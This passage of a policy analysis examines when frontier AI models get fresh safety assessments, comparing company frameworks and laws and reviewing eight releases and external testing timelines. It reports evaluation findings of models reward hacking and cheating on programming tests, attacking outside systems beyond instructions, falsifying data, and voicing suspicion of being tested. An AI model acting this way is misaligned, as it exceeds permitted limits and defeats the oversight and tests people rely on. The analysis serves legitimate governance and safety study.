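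It is hard to know how close a model is to needing a full assessment. OpenAI's examples of covered deployments include an incremental update with an unexpectedly significant increase in capability, but a developer has to test for such an increase to learn about it. OpenAI therefore uses automated evaluations that it can run often, followed by deeper studies if the results pass a preset level. This system depends on the automated evaluations, because a model they fail to flag never gets a deeper study.

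Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework requires a risk assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. Later versions of that model need another assessment if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. The problem in the five-release example could still occur, because a developer could compare each version only with the previous one and find no material change.

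Neither of these frameworks requires a new full assessment of a model after a fixed interval. In practice, they may still lead to more assessments than Anthropic's policy does, since the companies release new models often and can test more than they have to. But a company that makes a long series of minor updates has no deadline for assessing their combined effect.

Without numbers, the rules are also harder to check from outside. Anyone can see whether Anthropic has published a Risk Report in the last six months, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a model was significantly more capable than its predecessors and should have had its own analysis. Roughly once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. A fourfold limit on effective compute wasn't simple to verify either, because only the company had the training data and tests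 needed to calculate it, but an auditor with access could have checked a specific number.

### The European code

The European Union's AI Act sets extra duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any such model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has this risk. Companies can use a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it.

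A signatory must complete a full assessment before putting such a model on the market and send a report to the EU's AI Office. It runs lighter tests during development at trigger points it defines, based on criteria such as elapsed time, training compute or stages of development. It must update the report when a change materially undermines the case for the model's safety. Such changes can include better fine-tuning, new tools and more computation when the model is used, so the code covers several improvements that a measure of training compute would miss.

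For a company's most capable models, the code also requires an updated report at least every six months, unless nothing has changed, the company will release a more capable model within a month, or the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A company also doesn't have to bring in independent outside evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer."

A model can qualify as similarly safe only if the reference model it is compared with has been through the full process with an acceptable result. The model must raise no new kind of systemic risk and have no known difference from the reference model that is likely to increase the risk. Its scores on suitable benchmarks must also be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially affect risk.

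This exemption is sensible because a weaker or nearly identical model rarely needs a whole new study. Suppose the reference model scores 100, the company treats a three-point gain as negligible, and each release gains two points. The first release, at 102, is exempt, but the second, at 104, needs a full assessment because the company must still compare it with the reference model. If the first release could become the new reference after using the exemption, the second would be exempt too, and so would every later release that gained two points. The safest reading is therefore that only models that have had a full assessment, including outside evaluation, can serve as references.

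### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and review it every year. When they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified one, they must publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks.

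The law lets the developer decide the most important part of this trigger, which is when a model has changed enough to require a new report. The developer's framework must explain how it makes that decision. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law's general approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims. The approach is flexible, but a developer could comply with a rule that compares each version only with the previous one. The framework is public, so critics can at least see the rule and object to it.

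SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The requirement covers some models before release, but it is only useful if the company has carried out an assessment.

New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025 and takes effect in January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law, including the 10²⁶ threshold and the emphasis on published frameworks. However, it gives developers 72 hours to report serious safety incidents, while California generally allows 15 days. Illinois has since enacted its own law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as oversight based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

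California may soon go further. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover a hack involving OpenAI, which revived an argument about the stronger bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed. In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight.

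The table compares these rules with Anthropic's.

| Rule | What calls for an assessment | Baseline | Does time alone force a new look? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Fourfold rise in effective compute | Last fully tested model | Yes, after six months of improvements |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Public model "significantly more capable", or internal model with significantly greater risks | All models with a public risk analysis, including system cards | Yes, every 3–6 months |
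| OpenAI, April 2025 | Plausible chance of reaching a danger level that existing safeguards don't address | The danger level itself | No fixed interval |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | New frontier model, or a materially better version | Earlier versions of the model | No fixed interval |
| EU Code of Practice | New model with systemic risk, or a material change | A safe reference model, for exemptions | Yes, every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |
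| California's SB 53, with New York's RAISE Act similar | New or substantially modified model above 10²⁶ operations | Set by the developer | Only in part, through regular summaries on internal use |

### Why compute is a weak trigger

Lawmakers have good reasons to like compute thresholds. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, but it can't fully test a model's abilities until the model exists. The threshold also spares small companies a full assessment, because they can't afford enough computation to reach it.

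But the same number of training operations produces a better model every year. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train in one year would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ the next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after. The model would be just as dangerous each time, but a developer that trained it a year later would fall below California's threshold, and one that trained it just over two years later would also fall below the European one.

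In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that this is already a practical problem. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. Outside estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, but a developer can use it to find better methods and then train a powerful model with little compute.

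Soon after the disclosure, backslashN (2026) noted on LessWrong, in *backslashN's Shortform*, that the figure includes the later stages of training and called it bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Vladimir Nesov replied that Kaplan's statement was about most of the year's models, so the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more. If so, state laws would still cover Anthropic's most powerful models but might not cover a smaller one that was nearly as capable.

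A compute threshold can miss large steps in capability as well as small ones. A new method might produce a capability jump at 6 × 10²⁵ operations without crossing California's threshold. A minor update could cross it, because the law adds later training to the original total. If a developer used 7 × 10²⁵ operations to train a base model, 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning and 1.5 × 10²⁵ on an update, the update would push the model over the threshold even if it barely improved the model's capabilities.

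Counting the total prevents a developer from escaping the threshold by dividing a large training run into many small ones, provided it keeps building on the same model. If the developer starts again with a new base model, the count returns to zero, even if the new model uses everything the developer learned from the old one.

Effective compute solves part of the problem by accounting for better algorithms, but it is harder to measure. Anthropic also planned to track it during pretraining, so, like pretraining loss, it would miss gains from reinforcement learning. Compute works best as a simple way to decide which developers the rules should cover. A law that covered all the advanced models of any developer above a compute threshold would be much harder to avoid than one that counts operations for each model separately.

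### Assessors inside the company

In autumn 2026, developers began to let outside assessors work inside their companies. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and track measures such as how much AI research is done by AI and how well people oversee AI agents.

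On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff had employee-like access, and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI agreed to embedded assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

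At Anthropic, this access does not depend on individual releases. An assessor with ongoing access can study an internal model, or notice that ten minor updates have added up to a major one, without waiting for a trigger. As an early example, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research across the company, a gradual change that an assessment of one model could easily miss.

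Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect secrets that could speed up other developers. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and disclose that important evidence was missing. Readers therefore know what METR concluded but can't check much of its reasoning. METR added that even people who had seen the redacted evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

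Continuous access may lead outside assessors to regard gradual changes as normal. The experiments on weather and near misses suggest that this can happen to people who watch a slow change every day. Regular comparisons with older models would help, as would replacing the assessors from time to time.

Under OpenAI's arrangement, whether an assessor can follow a series of small changes depends more on the agreed scope. An assessor whose scope covers the company's systems in general can do so. If the scope covers only one model or one safeguard, the assessor may never see the rest, and the question of when to commission a new assessment comes up again with each new scope.

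Amodei wants legislation to require embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing, audits, and speed limits that would prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Such a law would make it harder for a company to withdraw evaluators' access later. Legislators would also have to decide whether evaluators can only report problems or can also delay a model until someone has dealt with them. At NASA, nobody independent of the launch schedule had the power to delay a launch.

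## What AI developers did with small and large steps, 2019 to 2026

What developers did with particular models is better evidence on KR's claim than what they promised beforehand, because developers can do more than their rules require or interpret them leniently. This section compares eight releases by OpenAI and Anthropic, four of which the companies treated as small updates and four as large advances. Both companies publish long safety reports, so their record is weak evidence about developers that publish less.

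### Updates treated as small

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson said that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model", according to a news excerpt on AllSides (2025). The spokesperson was comparing the model with the best ones available, not describing how much it had improved, which in programming was a great deal. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* reports a gain of 21.4 percentage points over GPT-4o on a standard test of software repair. OpenAI also found that paid graders preferred websites built by GPT-4.1 to GPT-4o's 80% of the time.

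OpenAI may have run safety tests on GPT-4.1 without publishing a report. Some safety scores appeared in May, when OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT. They included two for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. GPT-4.1 scored 0.96 on jailbreaks written by people but only 0.23 on an academic test, where the smaller GPT-4o-mini did better, VentureBeat reported. Before then, SplxAI, a company that attacks AI systems to find their flaws, had judged GPT-4.1 three times as likely as its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow misuse, according to CyberScoop. Businesses that built products on GPT-4.1 in its first weeks had no safety report from OpenAI to compare with that result.

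Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, an update to Claude Opus 4, in August 2025. According to Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), the improvements were incremental and met neither of the policy triggers that would have required new tests for catastrophic risks. Anthropic ran automated tests anyway. It left out trials with human volunteers, attacks by human experts and testing by governments, and relied on the earlier results for Opus 4.

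Most of the new results were reassuring. Opus 4.1 cooperated with extreme misuse about 25% less often than Opus 4 and performed about the same on the biology tests. But it did slightly worse on some tests of reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to meet the literal requirements of a task. On programming problems that encourage cheating, for example, the rate of cheating rose from 9% to 12%. The average across all the reward hacking tests didn't change, but Anthropic thought the new model might be somewhat more likely to cheat in real use.

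The light retest also exposed a mistake in the thorough one. In one test, Anthropic gives a model impossible programming tasks and tells it not to cheat. The original report said Opus 4 cheated 5% of the time, but the correct figure was 19%. Opus 4.1 cheated 18% of the time. Compared with the published 5%, cheating would have appeared to more than triple when it had barely changed. Anthropic avoided this error by rerunning the old model beside the new one, which takes little effort when the tests are automatic.

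Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) scored 155.5 on Anthropic's general index of capability, compared with 154.1 for its predecessor, Opus 4.7. At the earlier trend of 13.6 points a year, the difference is about five weeks of progress. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had assessed in April but not released to the general public, scored 158.3. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 therefore argues that the new model's risks should be acceptable, because it is less capable than Mythos Preview, which had been through the full set of tests and whose risks Anthropic had judged acceptable.

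On that basis, Anthropic ran only automated chemical and biological tests. It held no red-teaming sessions, in which experts try to draw out dangerous abilities, and no trials with human volunteers. Experts who had tried Mythos Preview found that it saved time by pulling together the scientific literature but made errors that would lead to failure. Anthropic considered the chemical risk of Opus 4.8 to be "bounded by these prior findings".

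This is one study covering several steps, which the earlier cost model recommended, but the argument needs Opus 4.8 to be weaker in every way that matters. It outscored Mythos Preview in two places:

- It designed DNA fragments that evaded safety screening for seven pathogens out of ten, while Mythos Preview managed none. Anthropic believes that its grading script wrongly penalised a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview.
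- It was slightly better at predicting how well RNA sequences would work. Anthropic added a new measure covering only the top 5% of sequences, on which Opus 4.8 did much worse.

Both explanations are plausible, and Opus 4.8 also did worse on seven of nine general life-science tests. But human experts could have checked the explanations, and Anthropic did not consult them because it had already concluded that the model was weaker. NASA's reviewers reasoned similarly when they accepted O-ring damage as "within experience base". Anthropic had the stronger case because experts had studied Mythos Preview in detail, whereas the earlier damage that NASA treated as a precedent was itself a serious fault.

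The general index also did not reflect a larger change in a dangerous ability. In a test of writing attacks on the Firefox browser without safeguards, Opus 4.8 produced a full working attack in 22 of 250 attempts, compared with 3 for Opus 4.7 and 177 for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 was about seven times as successful as Opus 4.7, though their overall scores were nearly the same. Anthropic noticed because it ran the cyber tests. With safeguards on, neither Opus model made progress in any attempt.

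OpenAI's August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 is the other small step. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) covers new versions of Sol and Luna, two models first released in July. OpenAI reran most of its dangerous-capability tests in biology and cybersecurity and kept the safeguards designed for the July versions. It skipped the tests of whether the models could speed up AI research because Sol's abilities looked much the same as in July.

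OpenAI also skipped one of its three tests for the most severe biological risks. OpenAI goes by the majority of the three, and the other two had come out below the danger level, so the third could not change the verdict. Skipping it was efficient for deciding about one release, but it lost information about the trend across small updates. The July version of Sol had scored 0.529 on the skipped test, against a danger level of 0.600, and there is no August score to show whether the newer version had moved closer.

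The August release was a small step for OpenAI's testers, because it barely differed from July's Sol, but a larger one for ChatGPT users, because the new models replaced the older GPT-5.5 Instant. Plus and Pro subscribers got Sol, which made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on OpenAI's test questions but did significantly worse in simulated conversations about self-harm. OpenAI saw no such decline in trials with real users, and it released the model while it looked into the discrepancy.

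### Releases treated as large

In 2019, OpenAI split the release of GPT-2 into four steps because it worried that people would use the model to write fake news and spam. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as the first GPT. OpenAI published a version with 124 million parameters in February, followed by 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full model in November. Between releases, OpenAI and outside researchers studied how people might misuse the model and how well software could detect its writing. The public got access to the larger versions gradually, but OpenAI had the full model from the start.

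OpenAI studied GPT-4 for longer before releasing it. In August 2022 it began recruiting external experts to attack the model, and it released the model in March 2023.

Anthropic ran its full set of tests on Claude Mythos Preview, including expert red-teaming and trials with volunteers. It wrote a separate report on the risk that the model would act against its developers' intentions and concluded that this risk was very low but higher than for any earlier model. Anthropic later described the model's cyber abilities as a step-change. It didn't release the model to the general public, but that spring it released two weaker ones, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. This is close to Lewis's example of a developer with a powerful unreleased model. Anthropic had already assessed the larger jump, so it could approve the smaller public releases with little extra work.

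GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, is the best-documented large step. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber danger in its framework. The evidence came from tests over the previous few days, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI therefore learned of the possible danger after training the model but before releasing it. It had already paused some of its largest training runs for two weeks after what it calls the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents taking a cyberattack test compromised another company's systems.

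OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) confirmed the model's Critical rating, the first OpenAI had given any model. In one expert assessment, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them to run commands on the host computer. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections. It encrypted the model's files, required alignment tests before staff could use the model, and restricted its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. It also began monitoring outside customers' use of the model for unauthorised actions.

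OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called it "a significant step up in cyber capabilities". OpenAI tested whether models would try to attack nearby systems when they couldn't solve their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried 56% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also includes a harsher test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. The institute gave Astra a simulated cyber challenge that seemed to have internet access by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they prohibited using it.

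The two results are compatible, since OpenAI mostly claimed that Astra respects explicit restrictions. But a reader who saw only the company's test would get a more favorable impression of Astra. Astra also often considered whether the environment was simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected its behavior.

### From months of testing to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for testing its most powerful models. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), eight people familiar with the work told the newspaper that testing had become less thorough and had fewer resources. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports six months of testing for GPT-4 and days for newer models, sometimes less than a week. "This is when we should be more cautious, not less", one tester said.

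Johannes Heidecke, then in charge of preparedness at OpenAI, answered that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, is the most complete public list of testing times. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, did the research, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it. The list includes only releases with a disclosed duration, and testers who had access to a model for a week may not have worked on it all week. The times in the table below come from this list, except Astra's, which comes from OpenAI's system card.

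| Release | Outside tester | Time before release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Recruited experts | About 2.5 months |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks (accounts differ) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK institute, Apollo Research | Less than a week |
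| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days |

Testing time had dropped from months to days by autumn 2024, before the Financial Times reported it. Some of the drop arises because the early figures cover a whole programme of outside testing, while the later ones usually cover one organisation. But the 2026 times are still short compared with the European code, under which at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of this kind. Of the releases listed since the code appeared in July 2025, only GPT-5 comes close, since METR first got access four weeks before its release.

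Outside testers did not get more time with models that were large steps. The o1 models began the shift to reasoning models, which was a jump on three of Epoch AI's four measures, and METR had six days with o1-preview. The UK institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, a huge advance if METR's time horizon is taken at face value. Outside testers had two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose name suggests a variant of an existing model. With so few cases and different testers, this may be chance, but it is not the pattern one would expect if KR's argument were right.

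Heidecke was right that automation can make up for some of the lost time. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on one chip, to search for jailbreaks in the July version of GPT-5.6, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). For Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that staff had given to earlier models and had another model check for serious misbehaviour, which was more than any team of people could have read in a few days. The check found 34 cases for Astra and 73 for Sol.

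Automated tests help less when nobody has designed the right test yet. Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models, received an early version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, twelve days before the release. It declined to make a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop. Apollo had three days to test Astra. In one test, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in about half of all samples at its highest effort setting, Astra voiced suspicion that it was being tested, a problem that more runs of the same test would not have solved. Apollo said that, given this and the short time, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

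So OpenAI's answer works best for small steps, when tests written for the previous model still suit the new one. After a large step, testers need time to develop new tests, and on the available evidence they didn't get that time.

### What predicts the depth of an assessment

The table lists the eight releases. Nearly all the measurements come from the developers, so the company that decided how much to test a release usually also supplied the evidence of how big a step it was.

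| Release | Developer's description | Measured change | What it tested | What it skipped or shortened | Change in safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Too risky to release at once | Over 10 times the parameters of GPT | Misuse and detection, between stages | Standard danger tests did not exist | Release in four stages |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | "Latest milestone" | From about the bottom 10% to the top 10% on a mock bar exam | Months of outside attacks | Nothing reported | New safety training |
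| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | "Not a frontier model" | +21.4 points on software repair | Some safety scores, public in May | System card | None reported |
| Claude Opus 4.1, August 2025 | "Incremental" | 18 of 35 cyber challenges, up from 16 | Automated tests | Volunteers, experts, governments | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | "Step-change" in cyber | About five months ahead of trend | Full set, with experts and volunteers | Nothing reported | No general release |
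| Claude Opus 4.8, May 2026 | "Upgrade", below Mythos Preview | +1.4 on Anthropic's index | Full alignment study, automated biology | Experts and volunteers for biology, all chemical red-teaming | Similar kinds to Opus 4.7 |
| GPT-5.6 update, August 2026 | "More capable" than the old ChatGPT default | Close to the July version | Most danger tests | AI research tests, one biology test | Same as July |
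| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | "Significant step up" in cyber | First Critical cyber rating | Broad tests, inside and outside | Apollo had three days | Much stronger, inside and outside |

A report's length is a poor guide to its depth. The Opus 4.1 report is 22 pages long and the Opus 4.8 report about 250, yet both leave out the human trials and expert red-teaming in biology. Only about 15 pages of the Opus 4.8 report cover chemical and biological weapons, while nearly 40 cover the model's own welfare. The longer report does study the model's behaviour in much more depth, with a live contest for outside attackers and a search for failures in about 5,600 sessions of internal use.

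Anthropic's two releases in spring 2026 fit KR's claim best. They came weeks apart, under nearly the same policy. Anthropic ran biological tests with people for Mythos Preview, the large step, but not for Opus 4.8, the small one. But Opus 4.8 was also less capable than Mythos Preview, so either the smaller step or the lower capability could explain its lighter tests.

In three other cases, a small step led to a high level of capability or a large step led to a lower one. Opus 4.1 was slightly better than Opus 4, and so presumably Anthropic's most capable model at the time, but Anthropic tested it lightly because the step was small. That supports KR. GPT-4.1 improved a great deal over GPT-4o but stayed below the frontier, and OpenAI published no system card for it. In the same month, OpenAI published a system card for its stronger o3 and o4-mini models and reported a review by its Safety Advisory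 Group. The August version of GPT-5.6 had barely changed since July, but OpenAI already rated the model as highly capable in biology and cybersecurity and reran most of the tests. In both OpenAI cases, the level the model had reached predicts OpenAI's response better than the size of its last gain.

The companies' rules probably explain this split. In 2025 Anthropic's policy used a model's distance from the last fully tested model, while OpenAI's framework used a model's closeness to a dangerous level. Each company did roughly what its rule implied, and Anthropic did somewhat more. The rules could explain the record even if nobody felt alarmed by a jump or lulled by a small step. Psychology may still have shaped the rules, or may affect decisions that are not publicly reported.

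Step size does seem to matter for the expensive tests. Anthropic ran volunteer trials and expert red-teaming on biological risks for Mythos Preview, but skipped both for its two small updates. The cost model predicts this, because automated tests are cheap enough to run on every model and trials with people are not. By the same reasoning, tests of a large step can also cover the models that come after it. On 22 September OpenAI reported on two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in an appendix to the Astra card.

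The effect of step size is hard to separate from other influences. The two small updates from 2026 got fuller public reports than GPT-4.1 did, but by then California's law was in force and the European code had been published. Models had also become much more dangerous, which would have justified fuller reports without any law. Competition can't explain why GPT-4.1 and o3 got such different treatment in the same month, though it is the usual explanation for shorter testing. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) mentions a former OpenAI researcher's warning about an arms race. Government testers examined Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 but not Opus 4.1, because Anthropic didn't consider new government tests necessary for an incremental update. Some of OpenAI's caution with Astra came from the Hugging Face incident, which happened before OpenAI knew how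 capable Astra was.

A test also prevents harm only if someone acts on the result. KR's historical cases left open whether a worrying result would stop the work, and of the eight releases, Astra offers the best evidence on that question. OpenAI slowed down, releasing Astra with stronger safeguards 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out a Critical rating. It did so even though it had also found that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. The worrying results for the small updates concerned milder problems, and neither the cheating by Opus 4.1 nor the self-harm result for GPT-5.6 kept the model off the market.

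*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) suggests matching the depth of outside assessment to the size of the step. For a minor update or a low-risk new model, outsiders could question the model and read its answers. For a significant jump, they would also see some of its internal workings and receive substantial information about it. For a step-change, or when the decision to release depends on the results, they could get full access, including the ability to retrain the model.

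This would help outside testers a great deal, because they now often have only the lowest level of access, even to the most capable models. But the developer would have to decide how large the step was before outsiders had tested the model. Opus 4.8 was a minor update by the general index but seven times as dangerous as the previous model by the Firefox test. A developer could handle this by running its automated tests first and basing outsiders' access on the largest gain in any dangerous ability instead of the average gain.
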